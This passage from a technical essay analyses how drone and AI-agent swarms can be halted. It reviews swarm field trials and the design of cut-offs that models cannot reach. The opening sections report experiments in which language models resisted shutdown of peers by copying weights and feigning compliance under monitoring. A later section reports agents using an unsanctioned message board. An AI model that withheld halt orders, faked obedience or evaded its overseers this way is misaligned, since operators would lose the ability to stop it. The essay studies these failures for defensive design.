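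The replication also replaced the second agent with a human employee who would be fired for a low score. Four models protected the human about as often as they protected the AI agent, so loyalty among AI systems probably doesn't explain the behaviour. In the Qwen3.5 family, smaller models generally showed more of the behaviour than larger ones, though it did not decrease with every increase in size. This matters for drones because they can carry only small models.

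Most of these models date from 2025 or early 2026, and their makers have since released newer ones. Kimi K3, the newest model in the replication, still copied the other agent's weights in some runs, and its written reasoning usually included an acknowledgment that this conflicted with its instructions.

None of these experiments sent a halt order through a swarm, so applying their results to relays is an inference. Resistance might be weaker in the valley because a landed drone can fly again, whereas the agents in the experiments faced removal or deletion. But it might also be stronger, because members of a swarm work together constantly and the models protected trusted partners most.

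### Why more paths may not help

A model that withholds a halt order has the same effect on the network as a compromised relay that drops it. The usual defence is to have more separate paths than faulty relays. This works well when faults are rare and independent, but if every relay runs the same model, whatever makes one withhold the order may make them all withhold it.

Suppose the order can reach drone 57 by several separate paths, each with one relay that has a 10% chance of withholding it. The table gives the chance that drone 57 never receives the order under three assumptions about how the relays' failures are related.

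| Separate paths | Relays fail independently | Partly shared failures | All relays act alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.00% | 10% |

If each relay has a 10% chance of withholding the order and failures are independent, k paths all fail with probability 0.1^k. If all relays act alike, five paths are no better than one. The middle column covers a case in which every relay withholds the order in 5% of situations, and in the rest each relay withholds it independently with a probability of 5.3%. Each relay's overall risk is still 10%, but adding paths can't bring the chance of failure below 5%.

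Identical models don't always give identical answers, because most generate text partly at random and each unit is in a different situation. The real figure therefore probably lies between the extremes. But the Gemini results suggest that the shared part can be large, since a change in wording moved immediate compliance from 7% to 100%, and units in one swarm would normally all have the same wording.

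Using different models in different relays would help if the models failed in different situations. If two models each withheld the order in 10% of situations, independently, both would withhold it in only 1%. But all eight models in the peer-preservation study, which came from six companies, protected their peers, so a designer shouldn't assume that failures are independent.

Shared failures also make testing harder. A thousand runs of the same scenario can show how often a model withholds an order in that scenario, but they provide little evidence of how it will respond in others. Testers should vary the task, the wording and the stage at which the order arrives.

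They should also test the model in the response format it will use in operation. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) describes a model whose objective was to avoid being taken offline for ten minutes. It almost always rejected a harmful way of achieving this when it had to pick from fixed options, but chose the harmful action every time when it answered in its own words or used a software tool. A drone's model could therefore pass a questionnaire about halting and still disobey a halt order in flight.

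### Training for obedience or removing the choice

One response is to train models to obey halt orders and pass them on. One advantage is that a cooperative unit can finish writing a file, put down a load or choose a dry place to land before it stops, whereas a simple cut-off stops it in the middle of whatever it is doing.

However, training may change how a model resists without making it resist less. The replication measured peer-preservation at three stages of training in OLMo-3-7B, a small open model. The combined rate across the four kinds of misbehaviour hardly changed, at 16.3, 17.5 and 15.1 percentage points. But copying of weights fell from 9.1 to 2.8 points, while pretended obedience under monitoring rose from 0.7 to 5.0. A developer who measured only the copying would have thought the training had worked. This is only one model, and its training wasn't specifically aimed at halt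 orders.

The alternative is to keep the model out of the decision. A short conventional program, which the model cannot change or delay, checks the signature, forwards the order and starts the halt. On a drone, this program can run on the independent cut-off's processor and radio. The cut-off can still allow the model time for a good landing before cutting the power. The cut-off should also send the confirmation, because a model that gives a failing peer a passing grade might also report that a flying peer has landed.

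Using both the model's compliance and a separate cut-off is best, but the cut-off has to be reliable enough to stop the whole swarm on its own. Suppose the model ignores a halt order in 1% of situations and each cut-off fails in 1% of activations. A single unit then fails to halt only once in 10,000 orders. But if 100 units run the same model, they may all ignore the order at once, and there is then a 63% chance that at least one of the 100 cut-offs fails.

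A cut-off that the model can't reach doesn't solve Adam's problem either. If a drone learns to hover above people whenever it expects a halt order, its cut-off still works, but the operator may be afraid to use it. Training and testing therefore have to cover what units do before a halt order as well as how they respond to it.

Software agents are harder to separate from their cut-offs than drones are. An agent that can write and run programs may be able to change any program on the same computer, so the cut-off program should run under permissions the agent doesn't have, preferably on another machine. The cut-off also has to stop everything the agent has started, which an early version of the lease system for AI agents failed to do.

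The operator of a software swarm may not know how its members communicate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another shared an unsanctioned message board in July 2026, and that agents also used smaller boards.

An operator who doesn't know all the channels can't be sure of blocking a message that tells halted agents to resume. It is safer to withdraw what the agents need to work, such as computing time, network access and passwords. If these expire unless the operator renews them, the halt doesn't depend on finding every agent or on any agent passing the order on. But an agent that has copied itself to someone else's computer, or started a program there, may no longer need anything the operator controls. The operator then has to ask the owner of that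 computer to stop it.

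## What swarm trials have measured

Researchers have flown large swarms outdoors for about a decade. Several teams recorded how well their radio links worked, but hardly any recorded what happened when someone ordered a whole swarm to stop. Their results are therefore better evidence on whether a halt order would have reached the units than on whether the units would have stopped after receiving it.

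### Fifty fixed-wing drones

*Live-Fly, Large-Scale Field Experimentation for Large Numbers of Fixed-Wing UAVs* (Chung, Clement and colleagues, 2016) describes a flight of 50 small drones by the US Naval Postgraduate School. One person monitored the aircraft's health and another commanded the swarm. Each aircraft weighed 2.5 kilograms, cruised at 18 metres per second and carried a 2.4 GHz Wi-Fi radio that exchanged messages directly with other aircraft and ground stations. Commands went over the same network, often as one broadcast to many or all aircraft.

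Each aircraft also broadcast its position ten times a second, and the team counted how many of these messages every other aircraft received. While all 50 were on the ground, each generally received six to ten messages per second from each of the others. At six, a 40% loss rate, an aircraft would miss ten broadcasts in a row about once in 10,000 times if losses were independent. A halt order broadcast ten times in one second would then reach all 50 aircraft with a probability of about 99.5%.

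The network split as the aircraft took off, even though there was no jamming. Once 25 were in the air, they could still exchange messages with one another, but almost no messages passed between them and the aircraft on the ground. When all 50 were flying, in two groups of 25 side by side, some messages got through between the groups, but less often than within them.

These counts cover links between aircraft, and a ground station with a better antenna might have done better. They still weigh against relying on landed drones to pass on a halt order, because flying drones could barely receive signals from drones on the ground. Transmitting power may be part of the reason, since the aircraft transmitted at 10 milliwatts on the ground and switched to 100 when they detected takeoff. A landed drone that has to keep relaying should stay at 100 milliwatts, although this wouldn't improve its reception.

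Fixed-wing aircraft can't hover, so they halted by flying a holding pattern. If the onboard software detected an unsafe state, such as two conflicting behaviours running at once, it switched both off and sent the aircraft to circle at a safe place. The operators could also order a whole group to land, but the aircraft had to land one at a time. Launching them took 28 minutes, at an average of 33.5 seconds each. If they landed at the same rate, landing them all would also take 28 minutes, however quickly the order arrived.

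The only unplanned stop involved a single aircraft that began to behave abnormally. The team manually removed it from the formation, landed it safely and launched a replacement. Every aircraft carried two extra radios for debugging and emergency override. These work well for removing one faulty drone, but they are poorly suited to stopping 50 because they address one aircraft at a time.

### Letting any holder answer

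The same group also studied how to get data to every member of a swarm when many messages are lost. *Consensus-based data sharing for large-scale aerial swarm coordination in lossy communications environments* (Davis, Chung and colleagues, 2016) presents two algorithms, which the group tested in simulation and in live flights. The paper uses "consensus" loosely, to mean that every drone ends up with the same collection of data. No drone has to give up a value it proposed, so the impossibility results for voting don't apply.

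The algorithms work in rounds:

1. Each drone starts with its own data and a list of all the drones in the swarm.
2. In each round, it broadcasts a request that names the drones whose data it still lacks.
3. In the lazy algorithm, a drone answers only requests for its own data. In the eager algorithm, it answers with any requested data it holds, including data that came from other drones.
4. The rounds continue until every drone has everything.

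Suppose seven of eight drones have drone A's data and the eighth requests it. Under the lazy algorithm, only A answers. At a 90% loss rate, the request has a 10% chance of reaching A, and A's answer has a 10% chance of getting back, so the request succeeds in 1% of rounds and takes 100 rounds on average. Under the eager algorithm, all seven drones can answer, each with a 1% chance of success. If their losses are independent and their answers don't collide, the request succeeds in 6.8% of rounds and takes about 15 rounds on average. At a 25% loss rate, the lazy algorithm succeeds in 56% of rounds, so most of the eager algorithm's extra answers are wasted.

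*Adaptive Data Sharing Algorithm for Aerial Swarm Coordination in Heterogeneous Network Environments* (Zhang, Zhang and Yi, 2019) reports that simulations by Davis and colleagues showed the same pattern. At loss rates of 25% and 50%, the eager algorithm finished slightly sooner than the lazy one but sent far more data. At 75% and 90%, it finished sooner and sent less data, because drones using the lazy algorithm had to keep sending requests for much longer.

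*Transmitter-Selection aided Adaptive Consensus-Based Data Sharing for UAV Swarms*, a fuller 2019 paper by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, compared the two at loss rates from 25% to 90% and proposed a compromise in which only the best-placed holder answers. Every holder that receives a request measures its signal strength and starts a timer, which is shorter for a stronger signal. The holder whose timer runs out first announces that it will answer, and the others then stay silent.

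The table gives averages per drone from their simulations of moving swarms.

| Simulated swarm | Lazy | Eager | Best-placed sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 drones, 20–70% loss | 2.9 rounds, 18 bytes | 2.7 rounds, 49 bytes | 3.1 rounds, 26 bytes |
| 8 drones, 70–90% loss | 40.4 rounds, 425 bytes | 11.3 rounds, 184 bytes | 13.8 rounds, 185 bytes |
| Two groups of 5 merging | 15.4 rounds, 183 bytes | 7.2 rounds, 150 bytes | 10.0 rounds, 137 bytes |
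| 1 drone joining 9 others | 19.0 rounds, 145 bytes | 9.2 rounds, 123 bytes | 10.0 rounds, 98 bytes |

The drones sent messages twice a second, so at high loss the lazy algorithm took about 20 seconds and the eager one took less than six.

The shorter paper has a much worse result for a similar ring of eight drones. The loss rate started at about 90% between neighbours, and drones on opposite sides of the ring were farther apart. The lazy algorithm took 1,784 rounds on average, the eager one 97 and the best-placed sender 110. At two rounds a second, that would be nearly 15 minutes for the lazy algorithm and less than a minute for the other two. The lazy algorithm is probably slower because it has to wait for the worst link in the ring, whereas the others can go around it.

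Under the lazy algorithm, drones could get a halt order only from the station that issued it, so the 80 drones beyond its range in the valley would never receive it. The eager algorithm suits a halt much better, provided that each drone keeps asking for the latest halt number, since it can't otherwise know that a new order exists.

Relying on the best-placed sender is a poor way to spread a halt order. It saves at most a few dozen bytes per drone in most of these simulations, and a compromised drone can easily suppress the order by announcing first in every round and then sending nothing, because every honest drone that holds the order and hears the announcement will stay silent. Zhang and colleagues didn't design the scheme to withstand this. Their simulations also left out jammers, and their channel model bases the loss on a link only on distance, so terrain such as a ridge never blocked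 a signal.

### OFFSET's central dispatcher

Timothy Chung, first author of the 50-drone paper, later managed OFFSET, a programme by the US military research agency DARPA to develop swarms of up to 250 air and ground robots for infantry in cities. Its field exercises ran from October 2018 to November 2021. DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) counts six exercises, but Chung's *OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET)* (2021) lists the fifth as cancelled.

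Two teams built competing systems. Taranta's team used the mesh network described earlier. The other team, led by the defence contractor Raytheon BBN, sent everything through a central program called the dispatcher. Brown and Adams (2023) report in *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* that Raytheon's final fleet had 139 drones and 44 ground robots.

In the swarm described in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023), a commander wearing a virtual-reality headset issued orders from a room with no view of the vehicles. The dispatcher translated each order into instructions for individual vehicles, and a base station sent these over LTE, the technology used by 4G mobile phones. A vehicle needed a clear line of sight to the base station, so vehicles periodically lost contact behind buildings and trees, and other vehicles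 didn't relay orders to them. The robots planned their own routes, but halting them depended on central control.

Chung's briefing lists "Stop" and "Stop/Estop" among the orders available to Raytheon's commander, along with "Land In Place" and "Return To Launch". The commander could stop a vehicle from a short menu, and sometimes did so just to free one that was stuck behind others and give it a new destination. Stopping single vehicles was therefore routine. However, Adams and colleagues set out to measure the commander's workload, not how many vehicles stopped or how quickly.

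A vehicle that missed an order did not always keep going for long. The drones flew for 10 to 20 minutes and returned automatically when their batteries fell to a set level. This limit worked like a lease that nobody could renew in flight, but a 20-minute limit is of little use when a helicopter is approaching. The ground robots' batteries lasted through shifts of up to three and a half hours. A ground robot that was out of contact might not stop until it had finished its task, and it then waited where it was.

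Recalling the whole fleet at once would have risked collisions and delays at the launch area. Satellite positioning could be wrong by up to 5 metres, so the crew parked the vehicles 5 metres apart. Two neighbouring drones would still land on the same spot if each came down 2.5 metres off towards the other. Brown and Adams report that drones returning to the small launch area blocked one another and used up battery hovering while they planned another route. After a mass recall, the drones with the least battery left could be among those kept waiting.

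### A recall that came six minutes late

The final exercise took place at Fort Campbell in November 2021. On the 17th, gusts reached 28 miles per hour, the strongest the Raytheon team had encountered on a shift. The LTE network kept failing for the first hour and a half. Each time the team restarted it, they also had to restart the dispatcher and all the vehicles.

At 13:31 the commander launched a mission with 81 real vehicles available, but the control software wasn't receiving their positions and status. Almost immediately, drones of an older model, the 3DR Solo, began falling out of the sky. Adams and colleagues think the wind probably tilted them beyond a limit set in the drones' software. Team members urged the commander to recall all the Solos, but the commander couldn't issue orders until the vehicle data returned. The recall began at 13:37, six minutes after the launch. The account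 of that shift doesn't include the number of Solos that made it back.

This recall is the closest these exercises came to an emergency halt, and the delay arose at the operator's end. The system needed data from the vehicles before the commander could send them any order. That may make sense for a survey order, which depends on where the drones are, but it is a serious flaw in a halt. A halt order doesn't depend on any drone's position, so the commander should be able to send one without any vehicle data.

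An order can also fail because the operator hasn't selected any aircraft, as the pilot of the Melbourne light show found. Raytheon's commander could name particular vehicles, use a group label or let the dispatcher choose. An operator needs all three options for ordinary tasks, but a halt should go to every vehicle by default.

The commanders were also busiest when the system was failing. Adams and colleagues estimated workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and noise, and used a model to estimate visual workload because an eye tracker wouldn't fit under the headset. They classified about 3% of more than 12,000 estimates as overload. The longest unbroken overload lasted four and a quarter minutes, during the network trouble on 17 November and before the drones began to fall. Both commanders had helped to develop the system, so a less experienced operator would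 probably have struggled more.

### Orders that vehicles did not carry out

The next day, both teams flew at once, each on its own half of the town. Raytheon's team set out 140 real vehicles and the other team 181. Raytheon's commanders could see the other team's vehicles on their display but received only position and status data from them. To halt everything in the air, each team would have had to send its own order over its own network.

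At about 14:35, Raytheon's two commanders lost contact with their vehicles. The team traced the fault to part of the LTE network; no jammer was involved. They restarted the vehicles on the launch pad at 14:42, then had to restart the network and vehicles twice more over about the next 25 minutes. A drone flying at 10 metres per second could have covered about four kilometres during the first outage.

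Some vehicles also failed to respond when the network seemed to be working. Shortly after 14:06, commanders ordered several drones to take off and they didn't. Later, a commander ordered five drones to launch together and only one did. Two days earlier, the team had planned to launch all 91 of its vehicles at once in front of visitors, and 74 set off within the first 35 minutes.

These are failure rates for launching, not for halting. A vehicle needs a charged battery, a position fix and a clear route to launch, but far less to stop. Some of the 17 vehicles that stayed behind may never have received an order. But a drone that misses a launch order because its link is down would also miss a halt order, and Adams and colleagues suspect that the LTE network was already failing when the first drones didn't take off.

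The system didn't log a vehicle's data while it was out of contact, so vehicles are missing from the team's charts for the periods that matter most in judging a halt under degraded communications. On the 18th, the number of vehicles recorded as having a task only went up, for unknown reasons. An operator who relied on that count to confirm a halt would have concluded that no vehicle had stopped.

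### Stopping as part of the game

OFFSET stopped large numbers of vehicles wirelessly, but as part of the war game. DARPA placed Bluetooth beacons around the town to represent enemies and explosives. A beacon could "neutralize" a vehicle that came near it, and the vehicle then had to drop its task. Drones flew back and landed, while ground robots drove to a "medic" beacon if the swarm had found one and otherwise returned to the start.

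The beacons send a halt order from a short distance away, without using the dispatcher or the LTE network. On 16 November they stopped so many vehicles that the number at work fell steeply soon after the launch. Similar beacons could protect a fixed place such as a hospital landing pad, where vehicles should stop even if they have lost contact with their operator. But the beacons worked on vehicles whose software cooperated, and a real system would need signed messages to keep an enemy from halting vehicles the same way.

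In the game, a person restarted drones by walking through the launch area with a Bluetooth device. For safety, the person had to wait until many of the drones had returned and landed. Restarted drones either received a new task or resumed their old one. Resuming automatically would be a bad rule for a real halt, because the person restarting the drones stands among them.

### An emergency channel in a crowded band

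The mesh team's separate emergency channel, which made all its aircraft land and disarm, was the closest OFFSET came to a dedicated swarm-wide halt. Taranta and colleagues describe it as a command to the aircraft, which leaves out the 90 ground robots in their 174-vehicle swarm. The channel used the 2.4 GHz range, as did all the mesh radios, though most of the radios could also use 5 GHz. The emergency channel would still work if the mesh software crashed or the mesh became congested, but a jammer covering 2.4 GHz could block both it and much of the mesh.

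A smaller flaw was that the team's display used orange both for "killed" vehicles and for "unknown" ones, meaning those that had sent no message for seven seconds. If an operator used that display to confirm a halt, they couldn't tell by colour whether a drone had been stopped or had merely gone silent.

### Light shows and missions that carry on

The largest drone fleets to face a public emergency have been in light shows. In Melbourne, most of the drones accepted the order to hold but lost height anyway. In Orlando, the pilot let the show continue, so the incident provides no data on halting.

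Neither fleet relayed orders from drone to drone, so the accidents can't show how well a decentralized halt works. But the Melbourne accident shows that a trial should record the drones' movement as well as the orders they received.

Military trials under jamming have mostly tested whether drones can keep operating, rather than whether they can be halted. DARPA's Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) programme flew drones in 2018 and 2019 that were meant to continue their mission when jamming cut them off from the operator. A swarm that passes such a test may also keep going when jamming blocks a radio command to stop.

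Companies still advertise swarms that keep working when drones lose contact. In 2026, Lockheed Martin described a demonstration in which one operator controlled a truck-launched swarm that formed a defensive wall against incoming drones. The company said the wall "remained effective after two drones temporarily lost connectivity". This is the manufacturer's own claim, and it covers only the swarm's ability to continue its mission. A halt order sent over the same links while the two drones were disconnected would not have reached them.

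Lockheed Martin also says that any drone meeting some basic requirements can join the swarm, because the software isn't tied to one airframe. This is convenient for the buyer but makes halting harder to test. A new model may need a different halted state, and its motors may take longer to stop. One successful halt with the original drones would be weak evidence that the swarm would still halt after three other models had joined.

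### The measurements that are missing

None of these trials combined a halt order, a jammer and compromised units. Some experiments used robots that reported false measurements, the CODE flights tested whether drones could carry on, and the US Army's kill-switch tests used at most eight units and no adversary. Multiplying the success rates from these tests would be misleading, because the problems can reinforce one another. For example, a jammer that cuts most of a drone's links may leave it with only one neighbour, which may be compromised.

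Even without an adversary, the published results omit the most useful figure, the time from the operator's decision to stop the swarm until the last unit has physically stopped. The Naval Postgraduate School measured message delivery between aircraft, Zhang and colleagues measured simulated rounds, and the Raytheon team measured workload. Chung's list of what should come after OFFSET includes better robots, swarm logistics and defences against other swarms, but not ways to stop one's own swarm.

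A team could collect much of this evidence with little extra work, because every exercise has to end with all the vehicles stopping. It could send the final halt order at a moment the vehicles' software can't predict, and film the swarm to see when each vehicle stops. It could also program some radios to discard incoming messages, to imitate jamming, and some vehicles to drop or delay the order, to imitate compromised units. This would test the relaying, the timers and the confirmations together, though it wouldn't show how well the radios resist a real jammer.

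The number of separate halts matters more than the number of vehicles. Raytheon's team completed 20 shifts in the final exercise. If each had ended with a successful halt of 100 vehicles, that would make 2,000 vehicle stops without a failure. If vehicles fail independently, this would show at 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.15% fail to stop. But a fault in the dispatcher or shared software can affect every vehicle at once, and the team would have only 20 tests for such faults. Twenty successes in a row are still consistent with a swarm-wide failure in about one halt in seven.
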